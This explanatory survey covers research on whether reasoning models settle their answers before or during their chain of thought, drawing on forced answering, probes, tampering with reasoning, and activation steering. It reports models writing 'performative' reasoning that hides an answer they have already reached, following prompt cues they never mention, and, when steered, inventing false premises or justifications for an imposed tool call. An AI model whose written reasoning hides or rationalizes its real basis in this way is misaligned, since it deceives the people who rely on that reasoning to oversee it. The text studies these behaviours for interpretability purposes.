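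The accuracy lost by stopping early is a useful check on these figures. When Datta and colleagues removed all the reasoning, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and 60 on the numeric problems. When they used a trained probe to detect that the answer had settled and stopped the model there, they could save about 500 tokens per query while losing no more than two points. Stopping at random places saved a similar number of tokens on the multiple-choice questions but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points.

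A model can settle on an answer early and still be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the answer never changed in 39% of cases, but accuracy was only 5.2%, so in most of these cases the model must have started with a wrong answer and kept it.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, use the model's confidence as well as its answer. After each sentence of reasoning, they force an answer and record the probability the model gives it. They place the commitment point at the sentence that brings the largest rise in this probability. Every chain of reasoning has a largest rise, even one in which confidence builds gradually, so the definition alone doesn't show that commitment is sudden. But when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B solved competition mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

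Where that sentence appeared depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 26B, from Google, reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the task, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. Differences in training might explain this.

The reasoning before the commitment point appears to be genuine. GPT-OSS-20B often became fairly confident in one answer before settling on another. Chains with such intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as chains without them. When the model tried the same problem several times, it tended to consider the same wrong answers.

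Sentences beginning with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the commitment point as before it, so a reader can't use them to tell whether the answer is still in doubt. To test whether the text after that point affected the answer, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the commitment point, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they kept only the reasoning up to that point and altered 20% of its numbers, the answer stayed the same in 61%.

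This comparison is biased toward the conclusion that the later text has no effect on the answer. When only the later numbers were wrong, the model could still read the correct reasoning before them, but when the earlier numbers were wrong, it had no other reasoning to read. The later text still had some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs.

Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to detect the commitment point, and report that stopping there shortens the reasoning by up to 55%. One of the settings that reached 55% was Gemma 4 on competition mathematics, where the probe never detected a commitment in a quarter of the chains and stopped too soon in 16%. With GPT-OSS-20B on the same problems, a cautious stopping rule saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy, while a less cautious one saved 39% and kept 89%. On logic puzzles, stopping early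 saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

Extensive reasoning after the commitment point is not in itself evidence that the model chose before it reasoned. A student who solves a problem in five lines and spends another five checking it has still reasoned to the answer. Gemma 4 committed early, but on the problems that Scalena and colleagues kept, it seldom committed before doing any reasoning.

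### Does the text show that the model has an answer?

A model that reaches an answer early may say so, as in "So it's B, but let me check," or it may write as though it had not yet reached one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call reasoning performative when the model is already confident in its final answer but continues to write without revealing this.

They studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of four-option questions. One was a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly requires recall. The other was GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA whose 198 questions usually need several steps. They cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

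- An attention probe read the model's activations at every token so far. It learned which tokens deserved the most weight and combined them into a prediction.
- Forced answering made the model itself choose an option.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text. Its instructions were to infer which option the model was heading for without solving the question, and to give no prediction if the text showed no clear direction.

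Accuracy depended on the probe's design. On MMLU, an ordinary probe that read one token at a time predicted R1's final answer 32% of the time, little better than chance. The attention probe was right 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the reasoning. Information about the answer seems to be present at only a minority of tokens.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start of the reasoning, while the text reader could not do so until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with much lower accuracy and improved together as the reasoning went on.

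Boppana and colleagues measure this by comparing how fast the methods improve. They divide the reasoning into twenty equal parts, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, and average the difference between the slopes of two curves. If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 0.85 to 0.95 over the whole chain while the reader's rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.95, the slopes are 0.10 and 0.55, so performativity is 0.45. In this example, the text greatly improved the reader's accuracy but barely changed the probe's. A score near zero means both improved at about the same rate.

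| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answering against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is extreme for R1, but GPT-OSS-120B's score on the hard questions is still about half its score on the easy ones, so it is too simple to say that hard questions produce genuine reasoning.

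A score near zero also does not show that the reader is as accurate as the probe. The measure compares slopes, so it would be zero even if the probe were 30 points more accurate from beginning to end. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering were more accurate than the reader. The size of the gap also depends on the reader's instructions. Gemini was told to give no prediction rather than guess early, whereas the other two methods always had to name an option. The gap on MMLU would probably have been narrower if Gemini had been told to guess more readily.

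Two individual chains show the difference more clearly. One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. As R1 began to reason, the probe gave more than 90% to option B and stayed there. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times. Another question asked for the output of a line of code in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the option that would be correct in Python 2, and its probability for that option rose to 90%. Then R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both its stated answer and the probe's prediction changed.

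Boppana and colleagues measured how often turning points, such as a reconsideration or a sudden realisation, appeared in R1's MMLU answers. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These responses contained 0.020 turning points per step, against 0.045 in the rest. The researchers conclude that turning points reflect real uncertainty. That seems right as a tendency, but confident responses still contained them at nearly half the rate of the rest, so a single "wait" is weak evidence of doubt. Turning points also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations tended to follow a shift, whereas for GPT-OSS-120B, turning points tended to come first. These patterns changed with the researchers' settings.

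### Easy and hard questions

Which questions are easy depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated their MMLU comparison on smaller models related to R1, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The full R1's answer was readable near the start of its reasoning. For the smallest model, readings of the answer were near chance at first, and the answer became readable mostly in the second half. This agrees with the 2023 experiments on addition.

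Scalena and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found that the model mattered more than the difficulty of the task. But to study how reasoning produces an answer, they had to exclude every question that a model answered correctly without reasoning. This removed the cases in which a model is most likely to choose its answer before reasoning. Among questions that require reasoning, difficulty may well matter less than a model's tendency to check its work.

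The lowest rates of early answers come from arithmetic. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model without special training in reasoning, on 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model wrote its own solutions, and Garcia made it answer after each step. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. Of the problems it eventually got right, it answered only 3.5% correctly after the first step. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figure was 4.1%.

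These results are compatible with the high rates on MMLU. On a word problem with several calculations, a small model has little it can recall and no options to guess from. On a question with four options, even a random guess will match the final answer a quarter of the time. Qwen3-4B also changed its answer on about four-fifths of the mathematics problems used by Datta and colleagues, which fits this explanation. But Garcia's figure concerns only the first step and doesn't measure how much text a model writes after it has worked out the answer.

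### When the model copies a stated answer

Garcia mainly studies a flaw in experiments that tamper with reasoning. Many worked solutions end with a sentence such as "The answer is 24." A model that reads the solution can copy the number and ignore everything before it. Altering the last part of such a solution will then change the model's answer, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the most important reasoning happens there.

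Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B complete solutions to GSM8K problems. Altering the final third of a solution reduced the model's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while altering the first or middle third did not reduce it. Most of the drop came from the sentence that stated the answer. When Garcia deleted only that sentence, altering the final third reduced accuracy by 4 percentage points instead of 76.

Garcia also varied the reasoning and the stated answer separately. The model was right 95% of the time when the reasoning was faulty but the final sentence gave the correct answer, and 40% of the time when the reasoning was correct but the final sentence gave a wrong one. It could often have worked out the answer from the reasoning, since in a similar test it solved 58% of problems when shown reasoning with no stated answer, compared with 6% when shown only the question.

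When given correct reasoning that ends in a false answer, larger models repeat the false answer less often. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated it between 59% and 100% of the time, depending on the version of the test. The rate ranged from 6% to 48% across models with 14 billion parameters, and was 1% for Qwen 2.5-32B. When Garcia moved the false answer from the end of the solution to a heading above the question, the rate for Qwen 2.5-7B fell from 59% to 2%.

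Garcia presents this as a problem for published findings, including those from 2023, but it affects some experiments more than others. In the 2023 test with inserted mistakes, the model itself wrote the reasoning after the mistake, so no old answer remained at the end for it to copy. Forced answering is also fairly safe, because if a model can't give the answer until the answer appears in its text, it did not have that answer early, whether or not it then copies. The number-altering test by Scalena and colleagues is more vulnerable, because the reasoning up to the commitment point may already contain the answer, and changing that number would give the model a wrong answer to copy.

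### Tampering can change how the model works

A model may instead ignore an altered step. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) argue that this makes the effect of reasoning hard to measure, because altering a step can change whether the model relies on it. They studied GPT-OSS-20B as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. The model can often do this without written reasoning, but it normally writes out the steps.

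To add 111 and 435, for example, the model wrote that 111 + 400 = 511, that 511 + 30 = 541, and that 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed 511 to 611 in the second step and checked whether the model then wrote 641 or still wrote 541. Across five kinds of step, it used the altered number 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final sum into its answer, it copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. In those other cases, it must have got the sum from somewhere other than the sentence it seemed to be copying.

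The researchers then let the model continue writing after the altered step, and labelled 60 of the results by hand. The model pointed out the error and corrected it in 73% of them, carried it through to a wrong answer in 3%, and reached the correct answer without mentioning the error in 23%. In one case of this last kind, the altered step had changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500, and the model subtracted 325 to reach the correct total of 427. The subtraction served no other purpose, so it is hard to explain unless the model already had that total. This is as clear a case of rationalization as these experiments offer, although the researchers provoked it by altering the step.

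The frequent corrections suggest that the model often detects the altered number. To see how this affects its use of the number, the researchers inserted the change into the model's activations at different layers instead of into the text. The model mostly produced the altered result when they made the change in the middle layers, and the original result when they made it earlier or later.

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the early layers check whether a number fits with the rest of the text. If it doesn't, later layers obtain the result in another way, perhaps from the original question. A change in the middle layers comes too late for the check but early enough to affect the calculation, while a change in the last layers comes after the model has computed its result. When nobody interferes, the number passes the check and the model may use it directly. If they are right, a model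 that ignores an inserted mistake could still depend on its reasoning in ordinary use, and experiments that insert mistakes will overstate how much of that reasoning has no effect on the answer.

The evidence comes mostly from one model on one simple task, and it would also fit a model that always calculates the sum in two ways and combines the results. The problem is probably worst on easy questions, where researchers also find the most performative reasoning, and smaller on hard ones, where a model that rejects a step has no easy way to replace it.

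### A forced answer may be only a guess

Forced answering adds no false statements, but it interrupts the model's reasoning, so the model has to name an answer even if it has barely begun. In the sequence at the start of this section, the first C might have had a probability of only 35%. If the model had then seriously considered every option and returned to C, the sequence would have been C throughout, and the answer would have looked settled from the start.

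Recording the model's confidence helps with this. Scalena and colleagues count an answer only when its probability is more than halfway from its level without reasoning to its level with full reasoning. But a model can still change its answer when confidence is high. Boppana and colleagues found that their probe's confidence closely matched its accuracy, so when it gave an option 90%, the model ended up choosing a different one about one time in ten. If the researchers had stopped R1 on the Python question when the probe reached 90%, they would have recorded a commitment to an answer that R1 was about to abandon.

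Forcing a model to answer can also distort the result. In the relatives of R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the reasoning than in the first, although the probe's accuracy did not fall in the same way. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the interrupted model relied too heavily on whatever it had just been working out. This is more likely than that the models became less settled as they approached the end. Scalena and colleagues also acknowledge that the words they add may push a model to commit when it would otherwise have kept deliberating.

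An unchanged answer is also poor evidence that the later reasoning served no purpose. A model might have the correct answer halfway through 95% of its chains, then use the second half to check its work and correct the mistake in the other 5%. A forced answer at the midpoint would match the final one in 95% of chains, but always stopping there would lower accuracy by five percentage points. Researchers see small losses in accuracy when they stop models early, which is roughly what one would expect if some of the later text were checking of this kind.

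Reasoning that checks an early answer could overturn it if it were wrong, while rationalization would support it anyway. When the early answer survives to the end of the chain, forced answering can't show which of the two happened. It also can't show that the early answer caused the later one, since the model might have reached the same conclusion twice by different routes. To test for causation, researchers have to change the early answer inside the model and see whether the reasoning changes to support the new one.

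## Reading and altering the answer inside the model

If a model already has an answer when it starts to reason, its internal activations at that moment should contain some trace of it. Researchers look for this trace with a probe. They can then change that part of the activations, keeping the question the same, and see whether the model argues for a different answer.

### How the same vector reads and steers

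At each token and layer, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a vector. The simplest probe compares two averages. Researchers run the model on many yes-or-no questions, record the activations at the last token before the reasoning, and sort these records by the answer the model eventually gives. If *μ*(yes) and *μ*(no) are the averages of the two groups, the probe is their difference:

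*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no).

For a new question with activations *x*, the probe's score is the cosine of the angle between *x* and *w*:

*s* = (*x* · *w*) / (|*x*| |*w*|).

Suppose the activations were only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before a yes and (1, 1) before a no. Then *w* is (2, 0). A question with activations (2.8, 1.4) scores 0.89 and one with (0.9, 1.2) scores 0.60, so the probe ranks the first as more likely to end in a yes. The usual measure of such a ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen yes case scores higher than a randomly chosen no case. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

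To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the same vector while it runs:

*x*′ = *x* + *αw*.

A positive *α* pushes towards yes and a negative one towards no. With *α* = 1, the push equals the average distance between the two groups, so (0.9, 1.2) becomes (2.9, 1.2). If *w* were only correlated with the answer, adding it should not move the answer in the intended direction.

### Yes-or-no questions

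Cox and colleagues built these probes for five small models without special training in reasoning. In addition to the sports questions, they asked whether a sentence contains an anachronism (an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, for instance), whether some behaviour is socially acceptable, and whether a statement follows from a few premises. Each probe learned from 500 questions and faced another 500. The researchers shuffled which letter stood for yes, so a probe could not succeed by detecting a preference for option A. These are the AUC scores just before the reasoning:

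| Model | Anachronisms | Social behaviour | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

Logical deduction has the lowest scores, and reasoning improved accuracy most on this task. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out the answer to these problems while they reason. The differences between tasks support this conclusion, but those between models do not. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 percentage points from reasoning about logical deduction, far more than any other model, yet its answers were the easiest to read before it reasoned. Perhaps a more capable model both makes a better first guess and uses its reasoning better.

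Multi-step arithmetic is a clearer case of answers that form late. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kudo and colleagues in which probes identified the final answer 18% of the time and an intermediate result 51% of the time before the reasoning began. Within the reasoning, the figures were 95–100%. A repetition with other probes got 32% and 64% before the reasoning, still too low to suggest that the model had already finished the calculation.

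The near-perfect scores on anachronisms are possible only if the probe predicts most of the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. After reasoning, Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67.2% of these questions correctly. A probe that detected only whether a sentence contained an anachronism would therefore often disagree with the model, and its AUC would be roughly 0.7 to 0.8 instead of the observed 0.988.

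A contrary argument can change a pre-committed answer, even one that is this easy to read and that the model would give if nothing interfered. In another test, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5 make small changes to a model's correct reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The five models then changed their answers in 52–78% of cases on the anachronism questions, but in only 10–38% on the social questions, where the probes did equally well.

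### False premises and non sequiturs

Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction they had found affects the answer by steering the models on questions the models had answered correctly. They added *αw* at every token the model wrote, with *α* between −20 and 20.

A large enough change in any direction will damage a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions changes its answer about half the time. The researchers therefore also steered with random vectors of the same length as *w* but at right angles to it. These flipped some answers, and the share of flipped answers generally levelled off around 50%. The probe's vector flipped more answers in every combination of model and task. The difference was largest in the two biggest models, mainly because random vectors disturbed them less.

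The reasoning changed along with the answers. One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. The unsteered model stated a true premise and correctly called the sentence implausible. With *α* = 8, the model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Another question stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. The steered model repeated this, then concluded that it was implausible that limes were the cheapest.

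Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini classify the steered reasoning. In a random sample of 200 classified responses, 47 had a false premise from which the answer followed, as with Messi, and 40 had true premises but a conclusion that did not follow, as with the limes. Another 108 had both faults. GPT-5-mini labeled the other five sound, which must be a mistake, since all 200 answers were wrong. When it classified the sample again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger, so many of them probably occurred because steering disrupted the model's reasoning, not because the model was trying to justify an answer.

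Cox and colleagues argue that the false premises show intact reasoning, because the model had to select a falsehood that would support the imposed answer, and that the non sequiturs show steering can change the answer without going through the written argument. Both results could have another explanation. If *w* represents something like plausibility, adding it could have changed what the model recalled about Messi, and the answer could then have followed from the false fact. In that case the reasoning did cause the answer, and the same uncertainty applies to the example of Wayne Rooney and the yard line. In the limes example, the researchers were still adding the vector when the model wrote its final answer, so they may have just pushed it towards the word "no". They acknowledge this second problem and suggest switching the vector off before the answer begins.

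### Arguments for an imposed action

Esakkiraja and colleagues ran a similar experiment on decisions about whether to call a tool, with two reasoning models and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Their probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 for every combination of model and benchmark. Some of these predictions may have been easy, however. For example, the list of available tools in When2Call is sometimes empty.

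The researchers computed a steering vector from the activations before the reasoning, as the difference between the averages for calling a tool and not calling one. They added it to make the model call a tool where it otherwise would not, and subtracted it to prevent a call. They report that this reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest push, the rates were as follows:

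| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated task, which separated true from false statements in logic problems, reversed no decisions at all.

In one test, a user wrote "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the playback volume. Qwen3-4B normally noted that this tool cannot play music and told the user so. When steered towards calling the tool, it noted the same limitation, but then suggested that since the user wanted the song and the available function was the volume control, the right action must be to set the volume to 100, which it did. This is easier to recognise as a rationalization than the claim that Messi plays basketball, because the model starts from the real constraint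 and then reasons its way around it.

Two other language models compared the steered reasoning with the original. When steering induced Qwen3-4B to call a tool on When2Call, their descriptions agreed in 58 cases. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B invented support, such as a parameter value or an intention the user had not expressed. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

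Steering the model to prevent a tool call tended to produce hesitation instead. When asked to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model called the search tool after five sentences. The steered model deliberated over whether the tool also needed the state, wrote nearly three times as much, and ended by asking the user for more information.

Steering left many decisions unchanged. In one case, a user asked for an application's name and version, and the steered model began by writing that it needed a weather function, which was not on the list of tools. It then went through the listed tools, found none that fit, and declined to call one, as it had without steering. The decisions that steering reversed had mostly taken the model longer when it was not steered. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B's unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens in the cases where steering made it call a tool, and 158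 in the cases where it still declined. Seven of the eight such comparisons show a clear difference in this direction. Steering probably succeeded most often where the model was already close to deciding the other way.

Steering also worked better when Qwen3-4B reasoned than when it answered directly. On When2Call, it induced calls in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. This gap would be surprising if the decision were complete before the reasoning and the reasoning only reported it. The steered text probably helped produce the new decision, with each dubious sentence making the next more likely. But longer responses also give the vector more tokens to act on, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

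### Predicting that a cue will change the answer

In both of these experiments, researchers imposed the answer from inside the model. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, returned to cues in the prompt and tested whether a model's activations can be used to predict that a cue will change its answer. They tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The cue was an expert's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or an earlier reply in which the model appeared to have already answered.

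They sorted each response by comparing it with the model's answer to the same question without the cue. Suppose the cue favours B. If the model answers A without the cue and B with it, its reasoning is *motivated*. If it answers A both times, its reasoning is *resistant*, and if it answers B both times, its reasoning is *aligned*. Motivated and aligned responses end in the same answer and can look the same, so telling them apart requires knowing what the model would have answered without the cue.

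The researchers left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the cue and trained probes on the rest. Unlike a difference of means, the probes could also pick up patterns that no single direction captures. Probes applied before the reasoning began separated motivated responses from the other two kinds with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.82. They distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, although a more capable model reading the same text might have narrowed the gap.

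An AUC of 0.65 to 0.82 shows that susceptibility to the cue is partly predictable, but not that the model has already adopted the answer. A model that is unsure about a question is more likely to follow a suggestion, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting uncertainty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It studied probes that predict whether an answer will be correct, and found that early in the reasoning, activations added little across questions once the prediction accounted for question difficulty.

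Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to identify which option the cue had favoured. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU, with the expert's opinion as the cue, probe accuracy in one middle layer was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the cue as it approaches its answer, even though the text never mentions the cue.

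That may be right, but the model may not be following a cue just because a probe can read it. The probes could recover the cue accurately at the end even when the model had not chosen the option the cue favoured. The low point in the middle is also ambiguous, because these probes read one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that such probes miss answers that a probe reading all the tokens can detect. Esakkiraja and colleagues also saw a dip, about 5% of the way into the reasoning. It may mean that the model reconsidered, or only that the tokens at that point were about something else. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not alter the activations, so their work does not show whether the patterns their probes use help produce the answer.

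### The next word or the final answer?

When a model weighs several candidates, a probe that seems to detect its decision may only be detecting the candidate it is about to name. Han and colleagues tested for this by training two probes on the same tokens, one to predict the next candidate the model would mention and one to predict its final answer. They chose tokens just before the model first named a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one.

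Guessing is slightly easier for the next mention, because it is never the final answer. With *K* candidates, chance is 1/(*K* − 1) for the next mention and 1/*K* for the final answer. The researchers therefore compared how far each probe exceeded its own chance level:

gap = [accuracy(next) − 1/(*K* − 1)] − [accuracy(final) − 1/*K*].

For Qwen3.5-4B on the synthetic rule-following puzzles, the score was .966 for the next mention (chance .234) and .221 for the final answer (chance .186). After subtracting chance from each score, the gap between them is about .70. For Llama-3.1-8B it was .575.

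A probe too weak to read final answers would give the same result, so Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct answer to the activations. At a tenth of its full strength, this signal raised the probe's accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B's final answer to .317. The probe could therefore detect at least one kind of answer signal, but the model might encode its answer in some other form, which this check would not reveal.

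The result is a good reason to distrust a probe that scores well just before a model names an option, but it is a much weaker objection to the other experiments. On these puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance when it had to answer directly, and a probe found no sign of Qwen3.5-4B's final answer before the reasoning. There may therefore have been no final answer to read when the models first mentioned a wrong candidate. Cox and colleagues used questions the models could often answer directly. They read the activations before the reasoning, several sentences ahead of the answer, so their probes were not reading a "yes" or "no" that the model was about to write. The probes might still have detected how the reasoning was about to begin, since an argument that an iPhone is out of place would start differently from an argument that nothing is wrong.

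Han and colleagues also report a counterexample. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, let it reason at length, and used a probe that could read every token so far. The next option to be mentioned was readable at .230 above its baseline, and the final answer at .628 above its own. The final answer was already .402 above its baseline before the model had mentioned any option by letter. The model, task, probe and choice of tokens all differed from those in the first experiment. The researchers tried to find out which difference mattered by testing two models on both tasks, but the probes for the next mention failed to train properly on the puzzles.

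Their attempts to intervene were also inconclusive. They first tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B towards a different candidate with a vector derived from the probe. To check the method, they applied the vector where the model writes its answer, and it changed none of 400 answers. They concluded that the method did not work and drew no conclusion about the model.

They then replaced all the activations in one layer, just before the model named one candidate, with those from just before it named another. The next name changed to the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. These results give only limited support to the idea that naming a candidate has little to do with choosing it. The first result is almost guaranteed, since the replaced activations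 include whatever the model uses to write the next word. The experiment was also exploratory, and they set no threshold in advance for what would count as no effect.

### Three readings of a decodable answer

When a probe predicts a model's answer, it may be detecting a belief about what is correct, meaning an internal assessment that a statement is true or an option is right. It may instead be detecting the model's forecast of its own output, or its preparation for the next few words. A probe can succeed with any of these because they tend to agree in ordinary use. The model usually gives the answer it assesses as correct, and it eventually has to prepare the words.

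The evidence for beliefs is strongest on multiple-choice questions. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* found that models from three families encode an assessment of each option at the end of that option's text, before they have read the whole question. Steering along this "correctness direction" made the models invent reasoning for the option the steering favoured, though less so on questions that require step-by-step mathematics. These assessments are hard to explain as forecasts of a single final output, because each option has its own and the model is not about to write any of the options at that point.

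Cox and colleagues interpret their own vectors similarly. They suggest that the model represents a concept such as implausibility, from which an observer can infer the answer, and has no separate representation of the answer itself. When they converted each vector into the words it would make the model more likely to write, some were general judgements such as "impossible" or "unlikely" rather than labels for an answer. Other words had no evident connection to the task, so this is only weak evidence for their interpretation.

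These beliefs can be vague or mistaken. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found early signals of the final answer mainly on tasks that depend on understanding meaning rather than on many explicit steps. Answers predicted from these signals were less accurate than those the model gave directly, without reasoning first, which suggests that the signals reflect a rough impression rather than a hidden calculation. In the counterexample from Han and colleagues, on the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B answered incorrectly, the probe picked the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. So the probe was not detecting a correct answer that the model knew but failed to use. A mistaken belief would explain this result as well as a forecast would.

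Models sometimes encode the correct answer in their activations while generating a wrong one, according to earlier work cited in *Not One Belief* (2026). Researchers need cases like these to distinguish a model's belief about which answer is correct from its forecast of the answer it will give. They could, for example, instruct a model to give a wrong answer on purpose. A probe that reads beliefs should still point to the correct option, while one that reads forecasts should point to the option the model will give.

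Some outputs have nothing to do with what is true. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) trained probes on the tokens of the prompt alone to predict features of the output, such as whether it would follow a required format. A probe that succeeds at this forecasts the model's behaviour. The decision to call a tool is an intermediate case, because the probes used by Esakkiraja and colleagues may detect either a forecast of the call or a belief that one of the tools suits the request.

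A model's activations cause its output, so a researcher can forecast the output from them even if no part of the model represents a forecast such as "I am going to say yes". This matters for the comparison with the five-and-ten problem because the agent in that problem reasons from statements about its own action.

The software picks tokens partly at random, which also limits how accurate any forecast can be. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) considers a model that plays a guessing game and, when asked afterwards, says that its number was 7. The question changes the model's activations, and the 7 may have come from the random draw, so the reply doesn't show that the model had chosen 7 beforehand. Similarly, if a model has a 60% chance of ending its reasoning with a yes, its activations before the reasoning can reflect that probability, but not the results of later random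 draws.

The model's preparation of its next words best explains what Han and colleagues found on their puzzles, as well as any probe whose accuracy jumps one token before the answer appears. It explains little about a probe that succeeds before the reasoning starts. Han and colleagues claim that a successful probe can't establish that a model had an early answer unless researchers also check what else the probe might be detecting. They don't argue that the models in other studies lacked an early answer.

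### What steering shows about unsteered reasoning

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about a model's internals by the evidence they require. A probe shows that activations are associated with answers. Steering shows that a certain change to the activations alters the answers, on average and under the conditions tested. A stronger claim is that a model gave a particular answer because of its early leaning, which means that it would have answered the same prompt differently if the leaning had been different. Joshi and colleagues describe what steering finds as a handle for controlling behaviour, which need not be a variable that the model uses when no one intervenes.

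Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show that the two do not always go together. They gave a Llama model examples of English-to-Spanish translation with the Spanish words mixed up, and a steering vector made it translate correctly anyway. But the vector was 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations with mixed-up and with correct examples. For a Qwen model that had to put verbs into the past tense, it was 77 times as long. When the researchers shortened the vectors to the length of the typical difference, nearly all of the effect disappeared.

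The strength *α* gives a rough version of this comparison for the experiments on early answers, because *α* = 1 corresponds to the average distance between the two groups. The push that made a model treat Messi as a basketball player was eight times that distance. Esakkiraja and colleagues used strengths of 4 to 12, and up to 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. In both studies, the researchers repeated the push at every token. A few of Cox and colleagues' published examples flipped at *α* = 2, so not every change needed an extreme push. But in most of these runs, the models' activations were probably unlike any they would reach without interference.

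Results from Shih and colleagues also suggest a need for stronger controls than random vectors. In their Qwen model, three other vectors of the same size, all derived from real tasks or prompts, worked slightly better than the intended one, while a random vector had about a third of the intended one's effect. In the Llama model, only the intended vector had much effect. The random vectors that Cox and colleagues used rule out general damage, but they don't show that only the probe's direction would have flipped the answers. The control with true and false statements in the tool experiment is more convincing because it used a direction that represents something in the model.

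A more demanding test examines what the model does with the altered value. Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then changed a model's internal representation of one state without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the version of the task, compared with about 2% for random changes of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. This shows that the model was computing from the altered value, not merely being pushed towards a particular output.

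No one has yet shown this for an early answer. A comparable experiment would change the answer once, just before the reasoning, by about as much as it naturally varies, and then leave the model alone. If the model then produced reasons for the new answer that suited each question, this would be strong evidence that early answers shape the reasoning. Researchers would also have to try removing the early answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that removing a direction tests whether a behaviour depends on it, while adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour and may bypass the computation that would normally do so.

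The existing experiments show that these models can argue for a conclusion that someone else has imposed, often without any sign of conflict in the text. They do not show how often models do this for their own conclusions. Cox and colleagues steered models away from correct answers, which forced them to use false premises or bad inferences. An unsteered model whose early answer is correct can use true premises, and its reasoning may look the same whether the answer or the argument came first.

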